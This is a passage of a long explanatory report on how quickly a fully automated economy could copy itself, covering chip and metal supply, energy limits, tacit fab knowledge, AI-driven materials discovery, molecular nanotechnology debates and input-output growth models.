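Huawei's Ascend 950 is a more promising compromise. Its manufacturer uses older lithography machines instead of EUV, but the chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's estimate for one brain. The older machines need up to 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine, according to Tom's Hardware, so each chip takes longer to make. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese ones with the same power. A region with plenty of electricity might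 accept that. It would still need immersion lithography machines, which only ASML and Nikon make, and a supply of fast memory.

### Metals from poorer ore

Copper becomes harder to obtain as miners use up the richest deposits. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal. Smelting costs hardly change, because the mine concentrates the copper to a standard level before smelting.

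Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and machines. Binder therefore assumes that an economy twice as large would need to have mined about twice as much in total, and uses surveys of known deposits to estimate how poor the ore would become:

| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Rock per tonne of copper, before losses | Mining equipment per tonne, compared with today |
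|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row is the least reliable. If copper mining grew in proportion to the economy, a tenfold economy would have mined 8 billion tonnes, but Binder cites estimates that all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, total only 5–6 billion. The ore grade would also be close to the "mineralogical barrier" that the geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976, which for copper is probably at about 0.1%. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a plant can sort from crushed rock, but below the barrier the atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals. The plant then has to break down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

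Long before that, manufacturers could switch from copper to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire conducts 61% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness, so it needs 1.6 times the cross-section to match it, but it then weighs about half as much. A motor with aluminium windings is roughly 1.3 times as large and heavy, which is a problem in a robot's wrist but acceptable in most pumps and conveyor belts. Binder's figures also leave out new mining methods and the large amounts of copper and nickel on the deep seabed.

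Iron is plentiful. The richest ores contain only about twice as much iron as the poorest that miners use, so even at ten times today's output, the mining equipment needed per tonne would increase by a factor of at most 1.4. Iron supply matters more than copper supply for total tonnage because an industry that builds machines uses mainly steel.

Magnets that have to work at high temperatures contain dysprosium, a rare earth that occurs mixed with others in fixed proportions. To get enough of it, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in rare earths and store or discard the unwanted ones. Ferrite magnets, the common type without rare earths, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume.

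The time needed to open new mines may limit growth more than the amount of metal in the ground does. In an online exchange about robot growth, a critic cited global averages of more than a decade from exploration to a finished feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and starting production. Another participant replied that a three-year wait doesn't prevent yearly doubling, since miners could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before, just as chipmakers could start several fabs at once.

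This works only if someone has already found the deposits. Geologists have identified about 2.1 billion tonnes of copper, enough to double the 800 million tonnes in use once and supply most of a second doubling. Later growth would depend on exploration. Robots could drill many sites at once, but they would still need the first results to decide where to drill next.

### Oil and electricity

Oil would run short much sooner than metals. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 billion to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel vehicles and industry burned during construction. About 1,500 billion barrels remain. An economy five times as large would need at least 2,500 billion. A reader objected that factories can turn gas or coal into liquid fuel, and Binder agreed that the limit applies only to today's production methods. Gas is more plentiful than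 oil, and coal is more plentiful still, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. An industry that kept doubling would therefore have to run mostly on electricity.

Ten million robots, with half an AI chip each, would draw 17.5 gigawatts, well under 1% of the world's electricity use. This figure uses Binder's assumptions of 1 kilowatt for a working robot and 12 kilowatts for a server with eight AI chips. Producing materials would take more electricity. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so replacing the 23 million tonnes of copper that the world mines each year with half that weight of aluminium would take another 20 gigawatts.

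Power supply expands slowly because a new power station is useless until lines connect it to its customers. The lines may cross hundreds of properties, and the grid operator must check that existing cables and transformers can carry the extra current. Supply must also match demand at every moment. Solar panels are quick to install but need storage for nights and cloudy weeks, and Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries would be far too little. TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* notes that fabs need uninterrupted power and that a single EUV machine can draw around a megawatt.

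Some companies avoid the grid by building their own power stations. Világgazdaság reports that certain projects in Inner Mongolia can connect a plant directly to a data centre. Elon Musk's xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so one rich customer can expand quickly. Expanding a whole country's grid is harder. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the investor Heffernan cites a forecast that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028, and says that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. A difference that large suggests that permits, planning and investment explain much of the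 delay in slower countries.

### If every chip worker vanished

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not written down. AI Impacts, a research group, describes much of what chipmakers know as "local and illegible", because engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience. An AI could therefore lack this knowledge even if it had read every manual in the industry.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters. Lee imagines that every worker in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. AI systems that depended on those fabs could not keep running that long, since their chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts.

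Small details matter because chip-making has so many steps. If chips go through 1,000 steps and each step ruins 0.1% of them, only 37% survive. If each step ruins 0.01%, 90% survive. Real factories differ by about as much. Heffernan cites an estimate that 90% of TSMC's chips at one level of technology are usable, compared with 26% at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, although SMIC's lack of EUV machines probably accounts for part of the gap.

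Nobody has run Lee's experiment, but moving a fab abroad is a mild version of it. TSMC has 87% of its staff in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, and its first large fab in Arizona opened about a year late. Blaschitz says Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing would include, because the builders do the same work every day. A stranger would have to work out the rest. But the delay is a poor measure of what would happen if all of TSMC's experienced engineers vanished, because TSMC could send experienced engineers to Arizona, and permits and unfamiliar suppliers can also delay a fab.

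CXMT's memory chips are a somewhat closer test, because the company had to master a process that its South Korean competitors would not teach it. It is about four years behind them and wastes most of what it makes. This suggests that an experienced chipmaker can rediscover a missing process in years rather than decades. Lee's scenario is much harsher because it also removes the experienced chipmakers and the people who make and repair their machines. ASML says its local teams solve about 95% of problems with its equipment, but the rest need specialists from elsewhere.

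Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this know-how, because automating a skilled Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. Lee doubts that the profit would be large, since a fab might save some wages without running much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs, which companies badly want to do but find difficult because trained people are scarce. She is probably right about the incentive for chips, where demand already exceeds supply. The incentive is weaker for obscure suppliers, a problem Collier raised in the debate and one Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve.

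Her other reply is that AI may become good enough at learning that it doesn't need the workers' knowledge. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. How quickly it improved would depend on how long each trial took. Suppose a batch of wafers takes three months to pass through a fab and a fault appears only in the finished chips. Forty rounds of correction, one after another, would then take ten years. The AI could reduce the number of rounds by testing many settings at once and measuring wafers along the way, but thinking faster would not by itself get a batch through the fab any sooner.

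The two replies are therefore strongest together. AI trained on years of recordings of experts at work would need fewer trials, and general learning ability could fill the gaps in those recordings. Recording has to begin while the experts are still working and continue long enough to capture rare breakdowns.

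## AI design of new materials and microscopic machines

New materials could ease some of the shortages that would slow a self-copying industry, such as the lack of dysprosium for magnets that run hot. AI can already propose candidates far faster than laboratories can make them, but a factory can't use a material until someone can produce it reliably by the tonne. Some researchers have the more radical hope that microscopic machines could build things from simple chemicals and replace much of heavy industry.

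### How AI designs a material

Software proposes crystal structures and predicts which would be stable and have the right properties. A laboratory then makes and tests the best candidates, and the results improve the next predictions.

The simplest way to propose a structure is to take a known crystal and replace one element with a similar one. Generative models instead start with atoms in random positions and shift them in many small steps towards an arrangement like those in their training data.

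A crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. Suppose a new crystal contains equal numbers of atoms A and B, and chemists already know two compounds, A₃B and AB₃, with energies of −0.20 and −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. An equal mixture of the two has the same composition as the new crystal and an energy of −0.30 eV per atom. If the new crystal has an energy of −0.35, it is stable by a margin of 0.05 eV per atom. At −0.28, it would tend to break up into the other two compounds. Researchers call the line through the lowest energies the convex hull, and look for crystals on or below it.

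Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory, an approximate method for working out how electrons behave. This is too slow for billions of candidates, so an AI model first picks out the promising ones. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind's GNoME system did this over six rounds, adding the results of each round to its training data. The share of its selected structures that proved stable when checked with density functional theory rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end.

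GNoME found 2.2 million crystal structures that were more stable than the known alternatives. When these were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Before this, 48,000 stable crystals were known.

### The dispute over GNoME and the A-Lab

Google DeepMind announced the results under the title *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), though nobody had made most of these crystals or found a use for them. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures and traced each to a structure chemists already knew. About 11% of the entries on the list contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which would be useless in most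 products.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media, for *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that it stood by all its claims. It said that reusing known structures with different elements was part of the design, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Merchant and colleagues counted 736. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can identify real compounds, but they don't give a success rate, because the count leaves out failed attempts and nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted crystals.

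The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was meant to help make new materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them, and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then checks whether the intended crystal has formed and, if not, changes the recipe. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new.

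The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and checked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36, and the results for the remaining four were inconclusive. The A-Lab therefore showed that robots can make a chosen compound without help more often than not, but it did not show rapid discovery.

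Much of the dispute concerns disorder, in which similar elements share places in a crystal at random. Disorder is common in real crystals, but the calculations assume that each element has its own places. According to Leeman and colleagues, about two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals.

Higher temperatures favour disordered crystals. When two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the free energy (which determines the stable form at a given temperature) falls by *kT* ln 2 per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 1,000 °C this is 0.076 eV per site. The ordered crystal will form only if ordering saves more energy than this, and calculations at absolute zero cannot show whether it does.

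### How often predicted crystals form

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested 34 compounds that large public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined what formed. Only eight compounds formed ordered crystals of the intended composition, and three of those were already in the literature. Ten formed disordered versions, and eleven separated into several other substances.

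The predictions are often uncertain. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

A simple filter would have avoided most of the failures. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, lay below the hull, and had no vibrations that would pull the crystal apart. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Di Gianluca and colleagues derived the filter from the same 34 compounds, so it will probably do less well on new ones. But an earlier group that they cite made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by choosing from a family that chemists understand well and picking mostly compounds with large stability margins. Careful selection therefore seems to matter more than the number of candidates.

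Generative models have the same weaknesses. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's MatterGen to generate 32,768 candidate crystals designed for a chosen resistance to compression. They filtered these down to 75, tried to make four, and succeeded with one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. It formed in a disordered version that chemists had first made in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

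*Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* (2026) reports that MatterGen also becomes unreliable for crystals whose repeating unit has more than 20 atoms. The repeating unit of the compound in neodymium magnets has 68 atoms, so MatterGen would be a poor tool for finding a similarly complex replacement.

General language models can now search for new materials themselves. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well they find electrical insulators that conduct heat, which chipmakers need to stack chips. The best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run by calculation. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible recipe for making it.

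Recipes are a bottleneck partly because they depend on tacit knowledge. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) notes that published accounts often leave out critical details, and that automated equipment has so far had little effect on how fast chemists make new materials overall.

### What automated laboratories do well

Automated laboratories are better at improving a known type of material than at finding a new one. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that a laboratory called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter, using each result to choose the next recipe. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a company that can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day.

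An alloy of three metals, with proportions in steps of 1%, has 5,151 possible recipes. A laboratory testing 25 a day would need about seven months to try them all. With five metals there are 4.6 million recipes, which would take about 500 years. AI can estimate the properties of untested recipes from those of similar ones, so the laboratory can skip most of them.

People still set the goals and often change the strategy. The University of Chicago's *'AI advisor' helps scientists steer autonomous labs* describes software that monitors an automated laboratory and prompts researchers to consider a change when progress slows. Using it, the researchers improved the conductivity of a polymer that carries both ions and electrons by 150% over the previous best technique.

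### One alloy on its way to a factory

Much work remains between discovering an alloy and using it in a jet engine. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają sześć nowych stopów do druku 3D* (2026) reports that Yu Zou's team used an automated laboratory to find six promising alloys of nickel, cobalt and chromium in a few weeks. One of them, with 12% nickel, 62% cobalt and 26% chromium, is meant for jet engine parts that reach about 600 °C. In laboratory tests, it resisted softening about 4.5% better than Inconel 625, a widely used nickel alloy.

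A factory would have to produce the alloy in bulk before making engine parts from it. Cooling time grows roughly with the square of a metal's thickness, so the middle of a half-metre ingot cools about 2,500 times more slowly than a one-centimetre sample, which gives the elements time to separate. 3D printing, which the team has in mind, avoids this by melting a thin layer at a time. But it needs powder of consistent quality from batch to batch, and the printer must not leave pores where cracks could start.

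The next delay is ageing. A part that has to last 20,000 hours would take more than two years to test under normal conditions, so engineers test at higher temperatures. A common rule, the Larson–Miller formula, treats two tests as equivalent if

*T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

is the same for both, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *t* is the time in hours. By this rule, 20,000 hours at 600 °C is equivalent to about 970 hours at 650 °C, or 64 hours at 700 °C. However, the hotter test may cause damage that would never occur at 600 °C, or miss damage that would, so some samples still need the full time. AI can choose the tests and interpret the early results, but it cannot make a slow crack grow sooner.

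Qualification is the process of convincing customers and regulators that every part will be good enough. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that at least 99% of all parts are stronger than the weakest sample tested. Without assumptions about how strength varies, this takes 299 samples, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The samples should also come from several batches, so the factory has to be running properly before the tests can finish.

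The American company QuesTek used computer models to design Ferrium S53, a steel for aircraft landing gear. The steel first flew in 2010, after roughly a decade of work. The models relied on measured data about alloys and predate today's AI.

Faster discovery saves limited time because the later stages take so long. If a material normally takes five years to find and ten to scale up, test and approve, then finding it in six months cuts the total from 15 years to 10.5. Rock-Torcivia cites a research firm's claim that AI could sometimes reduce the usual 10 to 20 years to one or two, which would also require much faster testing and scale-up. An industry without people might save time on testing and approval by using a new alloy in its own pumps and accepting some breakages, but it would still have to wait to find out how the alloy aged.

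A material can also fail on a property that nobody asked the AI to optimise. The American Physical Society describes an AI-designed battery molecule that lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier candidates but did not dissolve well enough to use.

There is no well-documented case of an AI-found material replacing a scarce industrial input on a large scale. Some of the recent finds would increase demand for scarce metals. The jet-engine alloy is mostly cobalt, whereas Inconel 625 contains almost none. The three clearly new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made all contain platinum. Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026) describes two superconductors that AI helped to find, but both contain ruthenium, another rare metal, and work only within one degree of absolute zero. None of these projects aimed mainly at avoiding scarce metals, so they do not show that AI would fail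 at that goal. For now, plans for a self-copying industry should assume existing materials.

### Why smaller machines could copy themselves faster

Microscopic production would avoid part of this problem by arranging common elements, such as carbon, very precisely. It might also be extremely fast.

As a machine gets longer, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but its surface area grows only with the square. If it takes in material through its surface, the time it needs to take in its own weight is therefore proportional to its length. Shorter movements also take less time, as with the Autofac's one-fifth-scale tools. A machine one-thousandth as long might therefore copy itself 1,000 times faster.

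In organisms, doubling time is only loosely proportional to length. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and a rat is around 100,000 times as long. If doubling time were strictly proportional to length, a rat population would take nearly four years to double, but Forethought estimates that it can do so in about six weeks under good conditions. Fruit fly populations can double in days.

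Bacteria can take in simple chemicals and build complete copies of themselves in minutes, including the molecular machinery that does the building. Fruit fly populations can double within days, even though each fly has muscles, eyes and a brain. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as a plausible limit on how quickly an advanced population of machines could double.

These examples prove less about industry. Fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, so they are far from full closure. Algae come closer, because they live on light, air, water and dissolved minerals, but they make more algae, not steel beams or computer chips. Fast growth also ends quickly because food runs out. Otherwise, a single bacterium doubling every 20 minutes would have descendants weighing thousands of times as much as the Earth after two days.

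To replace heavy industry, tiny replicators would eventually have to stop copying themselves and make large, useful machines. Forethought suggests that they might do this by something like instinct or on instructions from an AI. An embryo's cells similarly divide and form a body, but only a kind of body that has already evolved.

### Feynman's shrinking machine shop

In a 1959 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested a way to build tiny machines. An operator would use remote-controlled tools to build a quarter-scale copy of a machine shop, then use that shop to build another at one-sixteenth scale, and so on. Six steps would bring the scale down to about 1/4,000. A billion lathes of that size would contain less than 2% of the material in one full-sized lathe.

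Feynman saw that looseness in the joints would get worse relative to the size of the parts at each step unless the operator improved the precision every time, and that very small parts would stick together. Such effects can matter even at the scale of millimetres. In 1994 the Japanese company Nippondenso built a working electric car 4.8 millimetres long, and a tenth of a microgram of lubricant in its wheel bearings was enough to jam it. People assembled its 24 parts by hand with a micromanipulator, and the car cost more than a full-sized luxury car.

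Engineers have had more success carving tiny devices out of silicon with chip-making equipment. Some of their micromotors have run for more than 300 million revolutions. But this method requires some of the largest and most complicated factories in the world, so it still depends on heavy industry.

### Drexler's case and Smalley's objections

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed building microscopic machines from molecules instead of shrinking larger machines. He made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his scheme, a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen point on a growing object, where it forms a bond. Repeating this with different molecules would build a diamond-like solid almost atom by atom. He calculated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make roughly its own weight in products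 every hour.

Heat makes every molecule jiggle, so Drexler had to show that the arm could hit its target. The typical error is √(*kT*/*s*), where *s* is the arm's stiffness. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so an arm this stiff should nearly always reach the right one.

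Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He wrote that a chemical reaction involves about a dozen nearby atoms, and that a machine would need a finger to control each one. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

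He also explained why Drexler's plan needed self-replication. A machine that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond. But if the machine consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in a second. After 60 doublings, or one minute, there would be about 10¹⁸ machines, which could make the diamond in less than a millisecond.

Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes already carry out precise reactions without controlling every atom separately; they only need to bring the right molecules together in the right position. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes do this but pointed out that they work in water, and he asked how a system based on them could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that biological machines would only be a starting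 point. They would help build stiffer tools that worked without water, in factories where fixed machines passed parts along conveyors and no machine moved around copying itself. Smalley thought Drexler was imagining that atoms would go wherever a computer directed them.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because enzymes are a clear counterexample to Smalley's objection. Smalley's question about chemistry was much harder to answer. An enzyme surrounds its target and guides the reaction from many sides, whereas a tool that presses from above has less control. Nobody has demonstrated a complete set of reactions for most of the products Drexler had in mind. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee took a middle position in *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed, and it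 called for experiments.

### What chemists have built since

Researchers have demonstrated parts of Drexler's plan. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place, by mechanical force alone. This shows that a tip can bond to an atom and later let it go, at least for silicon. The process is very slow, and the microscope is vastly larger than anything it builds.

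In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine in which a ring moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. Each link took hours, whereas a ribosome makes several every second. The machine also used up its thread, so each copy could make only one molecule of the product. Trillions of copies working at once still made enough to measure.

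AI may have helped most with the biological part of the plan. Drexler suggested in 1981 that chemists could begin by designing proteins that fold into useful shapes. Nobody could do this at the time, but AI models can now design proteins that bind to a chosen target or assemble into cages and rings. But these proteins are made of the same soft material as natural ones and work mostly in water, so Smalley's question about steel and silicon still applies.

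No artificial molecular machine has made a copy of itself from simple chemicals, or even a large share of its own parts. The claims about microscopic production therefore have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can place single atoms | Physics and experiments | Speed, and a wide choice of elements |
| Smaller machines can work faster | Physics | Solutions to sticking, wear and heat |
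| Microscopic systems can copy themselves within hours | Existing organisms | Products that organisms do not make |
| A small factory can make its own weight in an hour | Drexler's calculations | The tools and most of the reactions |
| Machines that could rebuild industry can double in days | Comparison with fruit flies and rats | Any design for such a machine |
| AI could develop all this within a few years | Conjecture about superhuman research | A known path, and evidence of how fast AI could follow it |

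The last claim matters most to forecasts in which AI skips the slow growth of ordinary factories. Forethought mentions that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before it builds a large robot industry. Some features of the problem favour a very capable AI. Simulations can rule out many designs, molecules react in a tiny fraction of a second, and one small laboratory can test thousands of variants at once. The research would therefore not require waiting months for each batch, as chip factories do.

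But the simulations would have to be accurate for the unfamiliar reactions that Smalley asked about. The 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tested were much simpler, and most did not form as predicted. Each new tool would also have to exist before an AI could use it to build the next, so some experiments would have to be done in sequence, and nobody knows how long that sequence would be.

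## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Ordinary factories already make nearly all the machines that factories need, so we can use statistics to estimate how fast they might copy themselves. The main thing they can't make is workers. If machines could do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and transport, factories could make their workers too, and growth would depend on how fast the economy's capital (its machines, buildings and infrastructure) could produce more capital.

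Economists often state such speeds as a continuous growth rate, *g*. Capital growing at this rate multiplies by *e*^*g* each year and doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years, or about 0.69/*g*. A rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year, and a rate of 0.35 means doubling every two years.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates for Forethought in 2025. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "billions", clearly a slip). If all of that output were new capital, the sector would match its existing capital in 5.4/2.6, or about two, years. Doubling would be faster because the first new factories would start producing before the last ones were finished. With continuous reinvestment, *g* is 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year, and doubling takes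 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two years for what the ratio leaves out. Building complex factories quickly costs extra. Human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital, and the robots replacing it would also cost money, but they expect round-the-clock work to outweigh these costs. Finally, they suppose that highly capable AI directing every machine could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. This last step accounts for most of the improvement and is the hardest to check, because no factory has ever been run by such an AI.

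Their second estimate is of how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks by assuming a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock.

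Davidson and Hadshar explain that these payback times are too short to be doubling times. A robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and the robots' price would have to cover about ten times as much of the factory cost each year. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be enormously expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, but it falls back to about a year if AI does the design and management that make up part of a robot's price today. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the first. They suggest a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but a few years at the end of the appendix.

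*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation, with a return of 200% a year, and points out that expansion would not have to be funded from the robots' own earnings. Outside investors would keep putting in money until the limit was how fast anyone could build robots. That is a good reason to count goods instead of earnings. Wages would also fall as robots multiplied, so a payback time based on today's wages would soon be out of date.

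### What an input-output table records

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for electricity in aluminium smelting, for example, gives the dollars of electricity used to produce each dollar of aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for another war. The US government surveys businesses every five years and takes several more years to assemble the tables, so the latest detailed set describes 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

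In an economy that consumes nothing and trades with nobody, each good has three uses. Industries use some of it up in making other goods, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest becomes new capital. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

or, with all the outputs that are not new capital moved to the left,

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*

where

- *x* is a list of how much the economy makes of each good in a year;
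- *A* is a table of current inputs, giving the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its own output;
- *B* is a table of capital, giving the amount of each good that an industry must hold as equipment or buildings per unit of yearly output;
- *D* is a table of replacement, giving the amount of each good that an industry needs every year to make up for wear, again per unit of output;
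- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* as it is;
- *g* is the growth rate, the same for every industry.

If every industry grows at rate *g*, its capital must also grow at rate *g*. The capital of the whole economy is *Bx*, so the term for new capital is *gBx*.

The Von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of outputs satisfies this equation. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees one such rate and one mix of industries that can sustain it.

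QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out the original 1937 version of the model. It consists of activities that each turn one bundle of goods into another a period later. The economy can't use more of a good in one period than it made in the period before, and the problem is to find the largest factor by which all the activities can expand every period. Von Neumann proved that balanced growth has matching prices, at which the interest factor equals the growth factor and no activity earns more than that. In an economy that can double in a year, tying up a machine for a year therefore means giving up a return of about 100%, so delays matter much more than they do today.

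His model assumes that the economy produces every good it uses, which is the same as assuming full closure of materials and parts. In the theory, an "independent subset" is a group of goods that can be made without using anything from outside the group. An automated industrial core that left out consumer goods would have to be one.

### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only metal and machines. Making a unit of metal uses up 0.1 units of metal and 0.1 of a machine (through worn parts such as drill bits). Making a machine uses up 0.4 units of metal and 0.1 of a machine. Each unit of yearly metal output also requires 1.5 machines as capital, and each machine made per year requires 0.8. This capital wears out at 10% a year.

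Metal never serves as capital here, so all of it has to go into current production. If the economy makes *m* units of metal and *k* machines a year, then *m* = 0.1*m* + 0.4*k*, which means that it must make four units of metal for every nine machines. An economy that makes 40 units of metal and 90 machines a year uses them as follows:

| | Metal | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 40 | 90 |
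| Used up in making metal | 4 | 4 |
| Used up in making machines | 36 | 9 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 0 | 13.2 |
| Left over as new capital | 0 | 63.8 |

The capital in use is 40 × 1.5 + 90 × 0.8 = 132 machines. Adding 63.8 machines a year to 132 gives *g* = 63.8/132, or 0.48 a year, and doubling takes about 1.4 years. (The match with the ratio for US manufacturing is a coincidence.)

If the owners consumed half of the 63.8 spare machines, or traded them for things to consume, the growth rate would halve to 0.24 and doubling would take 2.9 years. If the same machines worked twice as many hours a week without wearing out any sooner, each industry would need half as much capital, and the rate would more than double, to 1.07. Working hours are therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

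### The result for the United States

Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same equation with 398 American industries instead of two. It adds a robot industry and a data centre industry to replace the workers. Each industry buys computing in proportion to its total wage bill, and robots in proportion to its wages for manual work. In the central case, a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees because it runs almost nonstop. About $425,000 worth of data centre, built around a server with eight AI chips, does the thinking of about 130 employees.

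Binder then adds one complication after another. The growth rates depend heavily on how many hours the factories run:

| What the calculation includes | Hours as today | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and drilling that need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
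| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. If none of its output were consumed, it would grow at a rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, doubling every 9 to 14 months.

The American economy grows far more slowly today because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing old capital. It also has nobody to staff extra factories. In the mix of industries that would grow fastest, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to about 17% and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, while robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. The economy would first need several years to shift towards that mix.

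The cost of robots and data centres significantly affects growth, despite their small shares. In Binder's table, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive cuts the round-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. That is still very fast growth, but the table does not support his claim in a later essay that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. A factor of ten is well within the uncertainty about how much computing a robot needs.

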